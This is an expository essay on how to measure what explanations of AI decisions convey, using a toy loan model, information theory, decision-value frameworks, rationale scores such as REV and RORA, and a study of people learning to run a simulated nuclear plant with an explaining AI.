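In *Axe the X in XAI*, Páez distinguishes between explaining one prediction and explaining a whole model, which developers often attempt with a surrogate, a simpler model that imitates the original. Páez credits the philosopher Stefan Buijsman with the idea that someone could also explain a single prediction by putting one person's facts into the surrogate. According to Páez, however, an explanation based on the surrogate's approximate rules is not strictly true, because a surrogate never matches the original completely.

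In the loan model, one such surrogate is the guess that two points out of three are enough for approval. It correctly predicts that the model refuses Carla, who has no points. But it implies that a guarantor would not help her, because she would still have only one point. In fact, the model would approve her with a guarantor. The whole rule implies correct reasons and counterfactuals only if it is exact.

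### Whether a counterfactual explains anything by itself

On Lewis's account, the guarantor sentence is clearly explanatory, because Ana learns something that her refusal depended on. But it doesn't have the form Hitchcock and Woodward describe, because it contains no generalisation. This matters for XAI, where counterfactuals are a popular form of explanation.

The argument for requiring a generalisation is that a counterfactual seems helpful only when people can guess the rule behind it. The applicant in Wachter and colleagues' example, who needed an income of £45,000, would assume that the bank has a threshold. If the bank had instead truthfully written "with a different last digit in your phone number, you would have been approved", the applicant would know one thing that changes the result but be more puzzled than before. People can also guess the wrong rule, as Ana did when she advised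 Ben to find a guarantor.

The counterargument is that a true counterfactual does identify a cause. If changing an input changes the output while everything else stays fixed, then the output depends on that input, even if no one can see why. This seems right, but a true list of causes can still be incomplete. XAI systems usually search for the smallest changes that reverse a decision, so they can miss causes that need larger ones. They also miss some causes if they change only one fact at a time. For example, Carla would be approved with both a higher income and a lower debt, but not with either alone, so a list of single changes would omit her debt.

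Whoever builds the system also decides which changes count as small, and can abuse that choice. A bank whose model used applicants' ethnicity could treat any change of ethnicity as enormous, so its letters would never mention ethnicity. The letters could be entirely true and still hide an applicant's best grounds for contesting the decision.

### Different questions about the same model

Van Fraassen (1980), in *The Pragmatic Theory of Explanation*, treats an explanation as an answer to a why-question. Three things define the question: its topic, a contrast class of alternatives, and a relevance relation that fixes what sort of reason the person asking wants. For example, "Eve offered him an apple" answers why Adam ate the apple rather than the pear, but someone who asks why he ate it rather than refusing it wants to know his motives.

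Ana can also ask about contrasts. If she asks why the bank refused her but approved a neighbour with the same income and debt, the answer is that the neighbour had a guarantor. If she asks why it approved her sister, who has high income, low debt and no guarantor, the answer is income. Both answers are particular information about the same refusal, but each corresponds to a different counterfactual.

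Van Fraassen also says that one question contains another if every complete answer to the first is a complete answer to the second. "What is the model's rule?" contains "Would Ana have been approved with a guarantor?", but the second does not contain the first. So the three kinds are mostly better understood as kinds of question than as separate sets of facts.

*The Contrast Theory of Why-Questions* (2022) argues that the contrastive reading of a why-question, properly understood, is equivalent to the plain one. If so, a contrast is a convenient way to say what one wants to know, but it does not add another kind of information.

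A more serious objection is that van Fraassen leaves too much to the person asking. *Empiricism, Objectivity, and Explanation* (Lloyd and Anderson, 1993) reports Wesley Salmon's complaint that a purely pragmatic account can't include objective relations of relevance, and his suggestion that Railton's ideal text could supply them. The complaint has some force for AI systems, because if relevance depended only on what people accept, the meal app's empty reasons might pass as explanations. Ana can choose her question, but the model determines which facts led to her refusal.

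### What it did, why, and what it will do next

Sanneman and Shah (2020) divide the subject differently. They measured the situation awareness of people working with autonomous systems, meaning roughly how well those people understood what was going on. *How informative is your XAI?* describes the three levels in their method: what an AI system did (Level 1), why it did it (Level 2), and what it will do next or in similar situations (Level 3).

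Level 1 has no equivalent among the three kinds. This does not matter for Ana, who knows that the bank refused her, but people who supervise a robot in another room may not know what it has just done. Level 2 roughly matches particular information. Level 3 mixes general and counterfactual information, since someone could predict the next decision either from the whole rule or from one similar case they remember.

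People don't have to reach the levels in order, although the numbering suggests that they do. A clerk who has watched the bank's model for years may predict most of its decisions without being able to give the reason for any of them. *How informative is your XAI?* makes a different criticism, that the levels classify XAI techniques but don't allow fine-grained comparisons between them. Scoring each level separately would partly address this, and the three kinds can be scored separately too.

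### A scheme with three scores

The following table is only an illustration of how to test for general, particular and counterfactual information separately. Some experiments with people already use separate test items for more than one of these kinds. The table gives two yes/no items for each kind and assumes that the bank's program checks income first.

| Kind | Item | Answer | What else it measures |
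|---|---|---|---|
| General | Can a higher income ever turn an approval into a refusal? | Yes | Counterfactual information, because it is about a change |
| General | Does the model approve everyone with low debt and a guarantor? | Yes | Counterfactual information, because one such applicant is Ana with a guarantor |
| Particular | Were Ana's low income and lack of a guarantor enough for refusal, whatever her debt? | Yes | Counterfactual information about a change in debt |
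| Particular | Did the program check Ana's debt before refusing her? | No | Nothing else |
| Counterfactual | Would the model have refused Ana if her debt had been high? | Yes | Particular information, because it is the first particular item in other words |
| Counterfactual | Would the model have approved Ana if her income had been high? | Yes | General information, because a stranger could have the same facts |

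Lewis lists several ways an explanation can be bad. For example, it may contain misinformation, be "stale news" that adds little to what people know, or not be the sort of information they want. Researchers can address false beliefs by scoring people's confidence, stale news by using control groups, and differences in what people want by giving separate scores.

For each item, participants either skip it or answer and say whether they are sure. A skipped item scores 0. An unsure answer scores +1 if right and −1 if wrong, so someone who guesses and says they are unsure will average 0. A sure answer scores +2 if right and −4 if wrong. If p is the chance of being right, the expected score is 2p − 1 for an unsure answer and 6p − 4 for a sure one, so saying "sure" has the higher expected score only when p is above 0.75. The researcher adds up the scores for each kind and divides by the highest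 possible total. With three items of a kind, someone who is sure of all three but wrong about one gets 2 + 2 − 4 = 0.

The control groups see Ana's facts and the decision but no explanation. Each kind needs its own comparison, because some answers are much easier to guess than others. Most people would expect a guarantor to help, but few would expect a higher income to hurt. Testing each kind on different people is also safer, because asking whether Ana's debt mattered gives a hint about the next question. That makes six groups, three with the explanation and three without.

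Suppose a researcher tests the guarantor sentence and gets these invented results:

| Kind | With the explanation | Control group | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | 0.05 | 0.15 | −0.10 |
| Particular | 0.30 | 0.20 | +0.10 |
| Counterfactual | 0.60 | 0.40 | +0.20 |

The separate scores show that people learned what would have helped Ana, but their picture of the model as a whole got worse, perhaps because they assumed that a guarantor helps everyone. Ana might be satisfied with this explanation, but the bank's developer should not be. The average difference, about +0.07, hides the loss and looks like a small benefit. Van Fraassen proposed judging answers to why-questions by, among other things, how likely they are to be true and how strongly they favour what happened over the alternatives, but he likewise doubted that it was worth trying to "combine all these aspects into a single-valued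 measurement".

The scheme can't make the kinds independent, because five of the six items measure two of them. Better wording won't fix this, because saying that some facts were enough means that changing the others would have made no difference, and a deterministic model gives the same result for Ana with changed facts as for a stranger with those facts. For the general items, researchers can reduce the overlap by choosing applicants who are very unlike anyone in the explanation, which is easier when the model uses many facts than when it uses three. For particular information, they can ask what the program actually checked, if they can find out the answer themselves.

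## Measuring an explanation in bits and in better decisions

A test with three scores shows what a group learned, but the result depends on which questions the researcher chose. With information theory, which Claude Shannon founded in 1948, a researcher can calculate, before anyone reads an explanation, how much uncertainty it would remove.

### Counting bits on the loan model

The entropy of something unknown, written H, is the average of log₂(1/p) over all the possibilities, weighted by the probability p of each. If n possibilities are equally likely, this is simply log₂ n. A coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit. A decision that comes out as an approval three times in four has only 0.81 bits, because anyone who guesses "approved" will usually be right. The mutual information between an unknown Y and an explanation E is the entropy before reading minus the average entropy afterwards:

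I(Y; E) = H(Y) − H(Y | E)

Ana does not know the bank's rule. A rule approves or refuses each of the eight possible applicants, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible rules. If she thinks they are all equally likely, her uncertainty is 8 bits. Her own refusal excludes half of the rules and leaves 7 bits.

| What Ana knows | Rules still possible | Bits of uncertainty left |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 256 | 8 |
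| Her refusal | 128 | 7 |
| Her refusal and the stated reason | 64 | 6 |
| Her refusal and the guarantor sentence | 64 | 6 |
| Her refusal and both sentences | 32 | 5 |
| The whole rule | 1 | 0 |

Once she knows she was refused, the whole rule gives her 7 bits and each of the two sentences gives her 1. If she read the sentences before hearing the decision, each would give her 2 bits, because each also reveals the refusal. Together they would give her 3 bits rather than 4, because both contain the bit about the refusal and Railton's principle is to subtract overlaps.

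The bit in the stated reason is about what would have happened to Ana if her debt had been high, so it is counterfactual information too. Counting bits measures how much information an explanation conveys, but not what kind.

These figures cover only what the sentences literally state. If the bank added that neither low income nor the missing guarantor was enough alone, only 36 of the 128 rules would remain, and Ana would get 1.83 bits instead of 1. Before the bank told her whether this longer statement was true, she could expect 0.86 bits on average, because the more likely answer, "no", would exclude only those 36 rules. Mutual information is also an average, so a single explanation can give more or less information than that average.

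### What the reader already believes

The stated reason can give another reader no information. A reader who already knows that debt makes no difference at low incomes has 32 possible rules left after Ana's refusal, or 5 bits of uncertainty. The stated reason gives this reader 0 bits, the guarantor sentence still gives 1, and the whole rule gives 5. In practice, most people would probably get 0 bits from the stated reason. Anyone who assumes that more debt never helps an applicant can already work out that the bank would also have refused Ana if her debt had been high.

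Suppose Ana goes further and assumes that a higher income, a lower debt or a guarantor can never hurt anyone. Only 20 of the 256 rules fit this assumption, and 14 of them refuse her. The guarantor sentence reduces the 14 to 8, a gain of 0.81 bits. But her assumption is false. The bank's real rule refuses some people with high incomes whom it would approve if their incomes were low, so it is not among the 8. A researcher who only counted bits would record this as learning, but a test of Ana's predictions could expose the mistake.

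The starting probabilities matter even more for larger models. With three hundred yes/no facts, a reader who thought every rule equally likely would start with 2³⁰⁰ bits of uncertainty, a number with 91 digits, and any explanation short enough to read would remove almost none of it. Real readers expect rules to be fairly simple and sensible, so they start with far less uncertainty, but nobody knows how to write down their expectations as probabilities. The IP score avoids this problem by testing people, but it needs a list of rules to test them on.

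### Why the split between kinds depends on the order

It would be convenient to report that an explanation contains, say, 4 bits of general, 2 of counterfactual and 1 of particular information. The chain rule of information theory shows why such a split is arbitrary. If R is the bank's rule and A and B are two pieces of an explanation, then

I(R; A, B) = I(R; A) + I(R; B | A)

The last term is the information B adds for a reader who already has A. The total is the same if B comes first, but how much of it is credited to each can change.

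Let the particular information be Ana's stated reason, the counterfactual information be the results of all three single changes to her facts, and the general information be the whole rule. Ana already knows that the bank refused her, so the total is 7 bits.

| Order of counting | Particular | Counterfactual | General |
|---|---|---|---|
| Particular, counterfactual, general | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Particular, general, counterfactual | 1 | 0 | 6 |
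| Counterfactual, particular, general | 0 | 3 | 4 |
| Counterfactual, general, particular | 0 | 3 | 4 |
| General first, then the others in either order | 0 | 0 | 7 |

Particular information adds 0 or 1 bit, and general information adds 4 to 7 bits, depending on the order. A researcher could average over all six orders, as SHAP does with facts, and get 0.33, 1.33 and 5.33 bits. This would be a fixed convention, but the researcher would learn nothing about the explanation beyond the total of 7 bits.

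The exception is Carla's case, in which two programs with the same rule refuse her for different reasons. If someone knows the whole rule and thinks the two programs are equally likely, a sentence identifying which one the bank runs gives them 1 more bit, all of it particular information.

### An ideal reader gains nothing

The stated reason and the guarantor sentence each give Ana 1 bit, but only the guarantor sentence helps her to get a loan. Suppose the loan is worth 10 points to her, and asking her aunt to be a guarantor takes away 6 because they don't get on. If she thinks there is an even chance that a guarantor would be enough, asking is worth 0.5 × 10 − 6 = −1 on average, so she doesn't ask and ends up with 0. If the bank tells her whether a guarantor would be enough, she asks only when the answer is yes. She then gains 4 points half the time, so the answer is worth 2 points on average.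 An answer about debt would be worth 0 points for this decision. The whole rule would give her 7 bits, but it would also be worth 2 points.

Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, judge explanations by how much they can improve a person's decisions. A researcher specifies the actions the person can take, the possible states of the world, the payoff for each combination of action and state, and the probabilities. The value of any information is the best average payoff with it minus the best average payoff without it.

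The first result seems to make XAI pointless. An explanation computed from a model's input and output adds nothing to the average payoff of an ideal reader who already has both. This reader always chooses the best action and knows the joint distribution, meaning how often each combination of input, output and explanation occurs together with each state of the world.

The proof uses a theorem that the statistician David Blackwell published in the 1950s. If someone can produce one signal from another without looking at the state of the world, the new signal can't be more valuable than the original in any decision. Someone who has the input and output could compute the explanation, so receiving it gives them no advantage. It also does them no harm, because they can ignore it. The same argument applies to the AI's prediction, which adds nothing for an ideal reader who already has everything the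 model used.

This result is consistent with the bits that Ana gained, because she knows her own facts and the decision but not the joint distribution. A bank with another rule might have refused her too and sent her a different letter. The ideal reader already knows how the bank's decisions depend on applicants' facts, so all three of Ana's explanations give that reader 0 bits. The result also assumes that the reader can see the whole input. If a bank's model used a score from another company that Ana couldn't see, an explanation could reveal something about that score, which might be valuable even to an ideal reader.

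When the assumptions do hold, an explanation can help only by making up for a limit in its reader. Guo and colleagues describe several such readers. Some take in the input only roughly, like a doctor who can't weigh every detail of an X-ray, and may find an explanation easier to use than the image. Others have the right beliefs but choose badly, perhaps because they are in a hurry, and an explanation may help them judge whether to follow the AI. A person who doesn't know how the inputs or the predictions relate to the truth can't do much with a list of weights, and would need to be told directly how likely the prediction is to be right.

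Guo and colleagues write that offering people such an explanation "assumes irrationality", which is a harsh term for having little time or not knowing the statistics. Their result is still a useful challenge to developers, who should be able to say which of the reader's limits their explanation is meant to overcome.

### Three values of an explanation

Guo and colleagues define three quantities, which a researcher can estimate one after another:

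- **The theoretic value** is the payoff of an ideal reader who sees the input, minus the payoff of one who knows only how common each state is. It limits how much anyone could gain over acting on those frequencies alone, and it is the same for every explanation of a given task.
- **The human-complementary value** is the payoff of an ideal reader who sees the input, minus the payoff of one who sees only the decisions people made without the explanation. It shows how much useful information people have not yet used.
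- **The behavioural value** is how well people do with the explanation minus how well they do without it, preferably in a randomised experiment. It can be negative.

The theoretic and human-complementary values each consist of a part that the explanation conveys by itself and a remainder that the reader has to find in the input.

The medical example from Guo and colleagues is about whether to order a biopsy. A biopsy scores 1 if the patient is ill and 0 if not, and doing nothing always scores 0.5. With real chest X-rays and hospital records, the theoretic value was about 0.12, roughly a quarter of what a doctor would score without looking at the patient's data. The human-complementary value was also about 0.12, so the human decisions captured almost none of the available gain. However, Guo and colleagues derived these decisions from radiology reports with a fixed rule, so no doctor made them.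 The study used blood tests to determine who was ill.

They then compared four explanations of a model's predictions: LIME, SHAP, the most similar patient with the same prediction, and the most similar patient with a different one. The similar patients conveyed more than LIME and SHAP did, but all four conveyed far less than the X-rays and records. The 0.12 could also change if similar cases were clustered differently. Guo and colleagues clustered them because almost every X-ray is unique, and without clusters an ideal reader who had seen the data would appear to know every answer.

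For behavioural values they reanalysed two earlier experiments. In one, people tried to spot fake hotel reviews. Highlighting the words that mattered most to the model raised accuracy by 10 percentage points (95% confidence interval 7 to 13), showing similar reviews raised it by 8 (4 to 11), and highlighting random words raised it by 7 (3 to 10). Most of the benefit of highlighting may therefore not have depended on which words were highlighted.

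In the other experiment, people judged whether reviews of books and beers were positive. Four types of explanation changed their accuracy by between −2 and +1 percentage points. People's own decisions already contained nearly all the information that the explanations could have given them, and Guo and colleagues argue that their method would have predicted that the explanations would not help much. That is plausible, but they already knew the results and looked at only two experiments. A prediction published before a new experiment would be more convincing.

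In the last demonstration, which is about the model itself, the task was to decide whether a small language model had learned from toxic comments. The explanations came from a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into features, and another language model described each feature in words. An ideal reader needed only the three most important features. The actual reader, the language model Qwen3-14B standing in for people, did no better with one or two features than with none. Its accuracy rose by 2 points with three features, 3 with four and 4 with five. The fourth and fifth features repeated what an ideal reader would already know from the first three, but they still helped the limited reader.

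In the medical and review tasks, payoffs depend on how well people judge patients or reviews, not on how well they understand the AI. With the same method, a researcher could instead define the unknown state as what the model would do if an input changed, and the behavioural value would then measure counterfactual information. But each value holds for only one decision. The guarantor sentence, for example, is worth 2 points if Ana loses 6 points by asking the aunt, and nothing if she has no one to ask.

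### Do explanations improve decisions on average?

Guo and colleagues cite "a recent meta-analysis of 370 studies" to show that explanations have disappointed so far. The meta-analysis, which combines the results of many experiments, is *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024). It covers 370 effect sizes, not 370 studies. These came from 106 experiments in 74 papers, and many of the experiments tested several conditions or measured several outcomes. Guo and colleagues also write that roughly half of the studies provided explanations, but the share among effect sizes was 38% (142 of 370).

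Vaccaro and colleagues measured effects with Hedges' g, the difference between two averages in units of the standard deviation. People with AI help did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23). The gain over people alone was 0.62 when the AI's output came with an explanation and 0.65 without one, a difference well within the margin of error.

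So the figure of 370 is wrong, but Guo and colleagues' conclusion from it is a fair summary of the result. The result is still weak evidence about explanations, because each effect size compares people who had an AI with people who had none, and the experiments with explanations differed from the others in their tasks, models and participants. A direct test would give everyone the same AI but only some of them the explanation. The experiments also measured performance on the task, so people may have learned a lot about the AI that the results don't show.

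The same researchers have since repeated the exercise for generative AI in *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), using AI agents to find the papers and extract the data, a total of 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53), and this time the gain was larger when the AI gave an explanation (p = 0.002), possibly because generative AI explains in sentences, which most people can use more easily than weights or highlighted words. But the systems that give explanations may also be better in other ways, which could account for the larger gain. Vaccaro and colleagues tested many characteristics without correcting for the number of tests, and they treat such differences as ideas for new experiments. The earlier finding that explanations make no difference may not hold for current systems.

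### Information that a limited reader can use

The ideal-reader result shows that mutual information is the wrong measure for readers with limited abilities, because it counts everything that unlimited computing power could extract. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of encrypted messages that contain full information about an opponent's plans. A person who can't decrypt the messages learns nothing from them.

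Xu and colleagues therefore define information relative to a family 𝒱 of prediction methods that the reader is able to use. The 𝒱-entropy of Y given X, written H𝒱(Y | X), is the lowest average of log(1/p) that any method in the family achieves, where p is the probability it gave to the true answer. Usable information, or 𝒱-information, is the reduction in this quantity:

I𝒱(X → Y) = H𝒱(Y | nothing) − H𝒱(Y | X)

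If the family contains every possible method, this is ordinary mutual information. With a smaller family, processing can create usable information, as decryption does. *Data Checklist* (2024) points out that such processing only makes existing information easier to use and adds no new information.

Suppose a clerk at Ana's bank sees each applicant's three facts and tries to predict the decision. The eight kinds of applicant are equally common and the bank approves half of them, so there is 1 bit to learn. A clerk who can combine all three facts gets the full bit, and one who can combine any two gets 0.5 bits. A clerk who can use only one fact gets 0.19 bits from debt or from the guarantor, and nothing from income. A colleague then adds a column headed "meets the condition for their income level", with a tick for applicants who have either high income and low debt or low income and a guarantor.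 The column adds nothing for the clerk who combines all three facts, but the clerk who can use only one goes from 0.19 bits to 1 bit.

That clerk now predicts every decision without knowing the conditions, because the new column repeats the decision under another name. Usable information about an output is therefore a poor measure of an explanation unless the researcher prevents the explanation from giving away the output.

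A more basic limitation is that 𝒱-information can never be negative, because Xu and colleagues require that the reader can always ignore X. Real people can't always ignore what they read, and explanations sometimes leave them worse off. Nobody knows which family of methods describes a bank's customers either. In practice researchers choose a type of neural network, which lets them estimate 𝒱-information from data much more reliably than mutual information. They then measure how useful the explanation is to that network.

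### Scoring written explanations

*REV* (Chen, Brahman and colleagues, 2022) applies usable information to rationales, short texts that justify an answer. Earlier automatic scores measured how much more often a model predicted the answer when it had the rationale. A rationale that merely repeats the answer scores very well on this measure, so REV is designed to count only the information a rationale adds beyond the answer.

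The method begins with a vacuous rationale, which combines the question and the answer in one sentence. For the question of where to keep mushrooms fresh and the answer "refrigerator", it is "Personal mushrooms can be kept fresh in the refrigerator." Chen and colleagues then train two language models to predict the answer. One sees only the vacuous sentence b, and the other sees b together with the real rationale r. For an answer y, the score is

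REV = log p(y | r, b) − log p(y | b)

A positive score means the rationale made the answer more probable than the vacuous sentence did. A score of zero means the rationale added nothing, and a negative score means it did not support the answer.

The average REV score was 0.79 on a set of common-sense questions with carefully written human rationales, and 0.24 on another set whose human rationales are known to be poor. People rated how much information four types of rationale added for 230 of the questions. REV ranked the four types in the same order as the raters did, but two older scores did not.

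REV does not measure whether a rationale is true. The language models GPT-3 and LaMDA answered 77% and 59% of a set of questions correctly, but their rationales had similar average REV scores, 0.92 and 0.99. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a rationale for a wrong answer can score well if it supports that answer with new information.

REV's baseline also causes a problem. The baseline is a vacuous sentence that contains the answer, so a model that reads it may have almost no uncertainty left for the real rationale to remove. *RORA* (Jiang, Lu and colleagues, 2024) tested this on yes/no questions. The human-written rationales were sets of facts, such as that Chuck Norris is a person, that horses are bigger than people and that people can ride horses. On average, REV gave these rationales −0.038 and gave rationales that merely stated the answer 0.147, although it was designed to rank them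 the other way round.

Jiang and colleagues propose a different method, called RORA. A small model finds the words that give the answer away, a second model produces copies of the rationale with those words changed, and the final evaluator learns to ignore whatever differs between the copies. Under RORA, the human-written facts scored 0.115 and the bare answers 0.038. Adding the answer to the facts hardly changed their score. RORA also ranked the rationales of four language models in the same order as human raters did.

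RORA is the better measure of whether a text supports an answer, but neither score measures what the text conveys about the model that gave the answer. A language model might well assign a higher probability to Ana being refused after processing a letter that falsely gave her credit history as the reason. This is the most serious gap in both scores as measures of information power in the sense used by Matarese and colleagues.

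### Short explanations and how much they leave out

An explanation can also be too long to be useful. The information bottleneck is a method for finding summaries that are as short as possible and still informative. If X is the input, Y is what the reader wants to predict and Z is the summary, the method looks for the Z that maximises

I(Y; Z) − β I(X; Z)

The first term is informativeness, the number of bits the summary keeps about Y. I(X; Z) is complexity, the number of bits the summary keeps about the input, and β sets how heavily complexity counts against the summary.

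For the loan model, a summary is a way of sorting the eight applicants into groups. The table compares five such summaries, with β = 0.25.

| Groups | Informativeness | Complexity | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| All eight applicants separate | 1 | 3 | 0.25 |
| Four groups, by income and the fact that counts at that income | 1 | 2 | 0.50 |
| Two groups, approved and refused | 1 | 1 | 0.75 |
| Two groups, low debt and high debt | 0.19 | 1 | −0.06 |
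| Everyone in one group | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The method prefers the approved and refused groups. Complexity here means how much of the input the groups preserve, not how hard the groups are to describe. By this measure, the approved and refused groups are as complex as the two debt groups, although "low debt" is much easier to explain than "high income and low debt, or low income and a guarantor".

Sanneman, Tucker and Shah (2023), in *An Information Bottleneck Characterization of the Understanding-Workload Tradeoff in Human-Centered Explainable AI*, tested whether these quantities match people's experience. They explained reward functions, which determine what an AI system tries to do by assigning points to the situations it can be in. In one domain the points belonged to the squares of a five-by-five grid, and in the other to colours. The explanations were heat maps that merged the squares or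 colours into one to eight regions. Some maps were the best possible for their complexity. Others grouped things by something irrelevant, such as a square's column, so that complexity and quality could vary separately.

Sanneman and colleagues used distortion instead of informativeness. Distortion is the average squared error of someone who predicts the points as well as the map allows. Unlike a count of bits, it treats a large error as worse than a small one. They expected people to understand less as distortion rose and to report a higher workload as complexity rose. Participants ranked features by importance, drew the path that would collect the most points, and filled in a standard workload questionnaire. Each domain had 45 participants after exclusions.

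The table gives the correlations, which run from −1 to 1. In each domain, the points varied smoothly in one version and irregularly in the other.

| Domain and points | Distortion and ranking | Distortion and path | Complexity and workload |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, smooth | −0.97 | −0.63 | 0.23 (not significant) |
| Grid, irregular | −0.83 | −0.68 | 0.53 |
| Colours, smooth | −0.47 | Not significant | 0.24 (not significant) |
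| Colours, irregular | −0.40 | Not significant | 0.18 (not significant) |

The link between distortion and ranking is well supported, since it appeared in all four cases. The link between complexity and workload is probably real but weak. It was significant in only one of the four cases, but became significant in both domains when Sanneman and colleagues combined the two versions and accounted for differences between participants.

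The path test failed in the colour domain, even with the data combined (p = 0.12). Sanneman and colleagues suggest two reasons. First, some participants found the best path by luck with an uninformative map, which left little room for better maps to help. Second, the heat map in the grid domain covered the same squares that people had to cross, while in the colour domain they had to look up each colour's value in a separate chart and then apply it to the grid. Distortion and complexity don't depend on where a designer puts the chart, so neither measures the effort of that extra step.

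## The power plant experiment

Matarese and colleagues tried the Information Power assessment on 55 people, who had to learn to run a simulated nuclear power plant. Some had an AI to advise them and others worked alone. Those who worked alone did better on the final test than most of the groups with an AI, although the researchers had expected the people with an AI to learn more. Matarese's doctoral thesis describes the same experiment and gives more detail about the test.

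### The plant

The simulated plant has eight features. Four are quantities: the reactor's power, the temperature of its water, the pressure in the core and the amount of water in the steam generator. The other four are the positions of the safety, fuel, sustain and regulatory rods. The safety and fuel rods can be up or down, and the sustain and regulatory rods can also be in the middle.

At each step the participant takes one of twelve actions, such as moving a set of rods, adding water to the steam generator or doing nothing. The program then changes the temperature, pressure and water level by amounts that depend on the rods. If the safety rods are down, fission stops, the reactor cools and the water level stays the same. If fission is under way and the participant lowers the regulatory rods, it speeds up. The plant then makes more electricity, but it also heats up and uses its water faster.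 (Lowering control rods into a real pressurised water reactor slows fission, so a participant who knew this might have done worse.)

Nobody told participants their two goals, which were to produce as much energy as possible and to keep the plant stable. Some conditions damaged the plant beyond repair and restarted the program. Matarese and colleagues call these events anomalies.

### A decision tree that acts and explains

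The AI was a decision tree that Matarese and colleagues trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and learns from the rewards they bring. Their algorithm grew the tree gradually, adding a question only when it improved the tree's decisions. Each path through the tree ends in estimates of how good each of the twelve actions would be, and the AI recommends the action with the highest estimate.

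If a participant asks what the AI would do, the program follows the tree using the plant's current readings to reach a recommendation. If the participant then asks why, the program gives one of the conditions it met on the way. For example, it might recommend adding water "because the water level in the steam generator is ≤ 25". This reason is faithful because the program did use that condition, but it is usually incomplete because a recommendation can depend on several conditions and the program gives only one.

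The experiment compared two ways of choosing that one condition. The classical way picks the condition nearest the top of the tree, where the most important questions are, but prefers conditions it has not used before. The contrastive way picks the condition where the path to the program's action splits from the path to the participant's. The program could compare the two paths because participants had to select an action before they could ask for advice.

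In a small invented decision tree, the first test is whether the pressure is above 150. If it isn't, the tree recommends adding water when the water level is at most 25 and doing nothing otherwise. The pressure is 120 and the water level is 20, so the tree recommends adding water, but the participant plans to do nothing. A classical explanation would be "because the pressure is at most 150". That is true, but it would also be true if the water level were above 25 and the tree recommended doing nothing. The participant can learn what was wrong with the plan from the contrastive explanation, "because the water level is at most 25".

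The two methods differed less over half an hour than this example suggests. Both drew on the same set of conditions, and once the classical method had mentioned the pressure, it would move on to the water. With the computer, 28% of classical and 14% of contrastive explanations were about pressure, while 19% and 30% were about the water in the steam generator. Matarese suggests in the thesis that the difference was too small to affect what people learned.

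### The groups and the test

Twenty-two people in Paderborn, Germany, worked with a computer that answered their questions aloud. Another 22, in Genoa, Italy, sat beside iCub, a childlike humanoid robot that made eye contact and smiled. Half of each group received classical explanations and half contrastive ones. Eleven more people in Genoa taught themselves. (The thesis gives slightly smaller groups of 21, 21 and 10.)

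Everyone had 30 minutes to discover the goals of the task and the rules of the plant. Participants with an AI also had to discover the rules it used. They could ask it as many questions as they liked, but it gave advice only when asked and could not operate the plant. All participants then ran the plant as well as they could for 10 minutes without help, and then took the test.

According to the thesis, the test had 34 multiple-choice questions: two about the goals, four about the purposes of the rods, nine about the plant's rules and thirteen about particular scenarios. Those numbers add up to 28, and the thesis does not account for the other six. The test also had two open questions, one about how the plant worked and one about how the AI worked.

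The method requires novices, so participants first described how a nuclear power plant works, and two students rated the answers. The groups did not differ significantly (p = 0.078), although the people in Germany seemed to know slightly more. With groups this small, a real difference could fail to reach significance.

### What people knew at the end

The two kinds of explanation produced no significant difference in test results, with either the computer or the robot. This is weak evidence that they were equally informative. With 11 people in each group, a standard comparison has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it is at least about 1.25 standard deviations. That would be a very large effect for a change in how a program picks one condition from a tree.

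The self-taught group stood out. In the table, t is the difference between the self-taught group's average and the other group's, divided by its standard error. Matarese and colleagues corrected the p-values for multiple comparisons.

| Compared with | Whole test | Scenario questions | Actions in training | Anomalies in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer, classical | t = 3.42, p = 0.013 | t = 4.21, p = 0.001 | t = 5.56, p < 0.001 | t = 3.77, p = 0.005 |
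| Computer, contrastive | t = 3.28, p = 0.02 | t = 4.13, p = 0.001 | t = 3.65, p = 0.006 | t = 3.35, p = 0.016 |
| Robot, classical | Not significant | Not significant | t = 4.46, p < 0.001 | t = 4.68, p < 0.001 |
| Robot, contrastive | t = 3.07, p = 0.036 | t = 3.92, p = 0.003 | t = 3.24, p = 0.022 | t = 4.26, p < 0.001 |

The significant differences were about 1.3 to 1.5 standard deviations on the whole test and about 1.7 or 1.8 on the scenario questions. These are very large effects, and the true effects are probably smaller, because only large differences reach significance in a small study. The groups did not differ significantly on any other part of the test.

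The paper is inconsistent about which group the self-taught participants did not significantly outperform. In the results section and the table, it is the robot group with classical explanations. In the discussion, it is the computer group with contrastive explanations, and Matarese and colleagues attribute this to one unusual participant in that group. The thesis contains the same contradiction and adds that removing this person would easily make the difference significant. The results section is more credible here because it gives exact statistics. The exception may mean little, since neither the paper nor the thesis reports that any assisted group did significantly better than another.

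The paper also describes the scenario questions in two ways. According to the results section, participants read about the state of the plant and gave the causes of a stated action, but according to the discussion, they had to work out the effect of a given action. The thesis supports the second description, because it refers to selecting "the effect of actions taken in particular scenarios".

The participants who taught themselves could answer more questions about the plant, but Matarese and colleagues found no behavioural differences between them and the rest when everyone ran it without help.

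### What people did during the half hour

The self-taught participants took more actions, produced more energy and caused more anomalies than any other group. This was partly because they didn't spend time asking questions and listening to the answers. But they were also faster than the assisted participants were on steps where those participants asked nothing (p < 0.001 against both the computer and the robot groups).

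Among people who worked with the computer, those who received contrastive explanations decided faster (p = 0.02) and took more actions (p = 0.039). The contrastive explanations were about one word shorter, which Matarese and colleagues reasonably consider too little to explain the faster decisions. Among people who worked with the robot, the kind of explanation made no difference to speed or to the number of actions.

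The researchers also recorded how often people gave up their own choice for the AI's. When participants asked for a reason and received a contrastive one, they switched to the AI's action 65% of the time with the robot and 47% of the time with the computer (p = 0.038). Matarese and colleagues conclude that contrastive explanations made the robot more persuasive than classical ones did, but their test compares the robot with the computer, not the two kinds of explanation. It was also the only significant result among several such comparisons, and the two groups were in different countries.

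### Why the self-taught group may have learned more

Matarese and colleagues think the people with an AI explored too little. They treat anomalies as a sign of exploration. They suggest that participants who worked alone felt free to break things, while those with an AI avoided mistakes in front of an expert and followed its advice uncritically. They add that confirming these biases would take further research.

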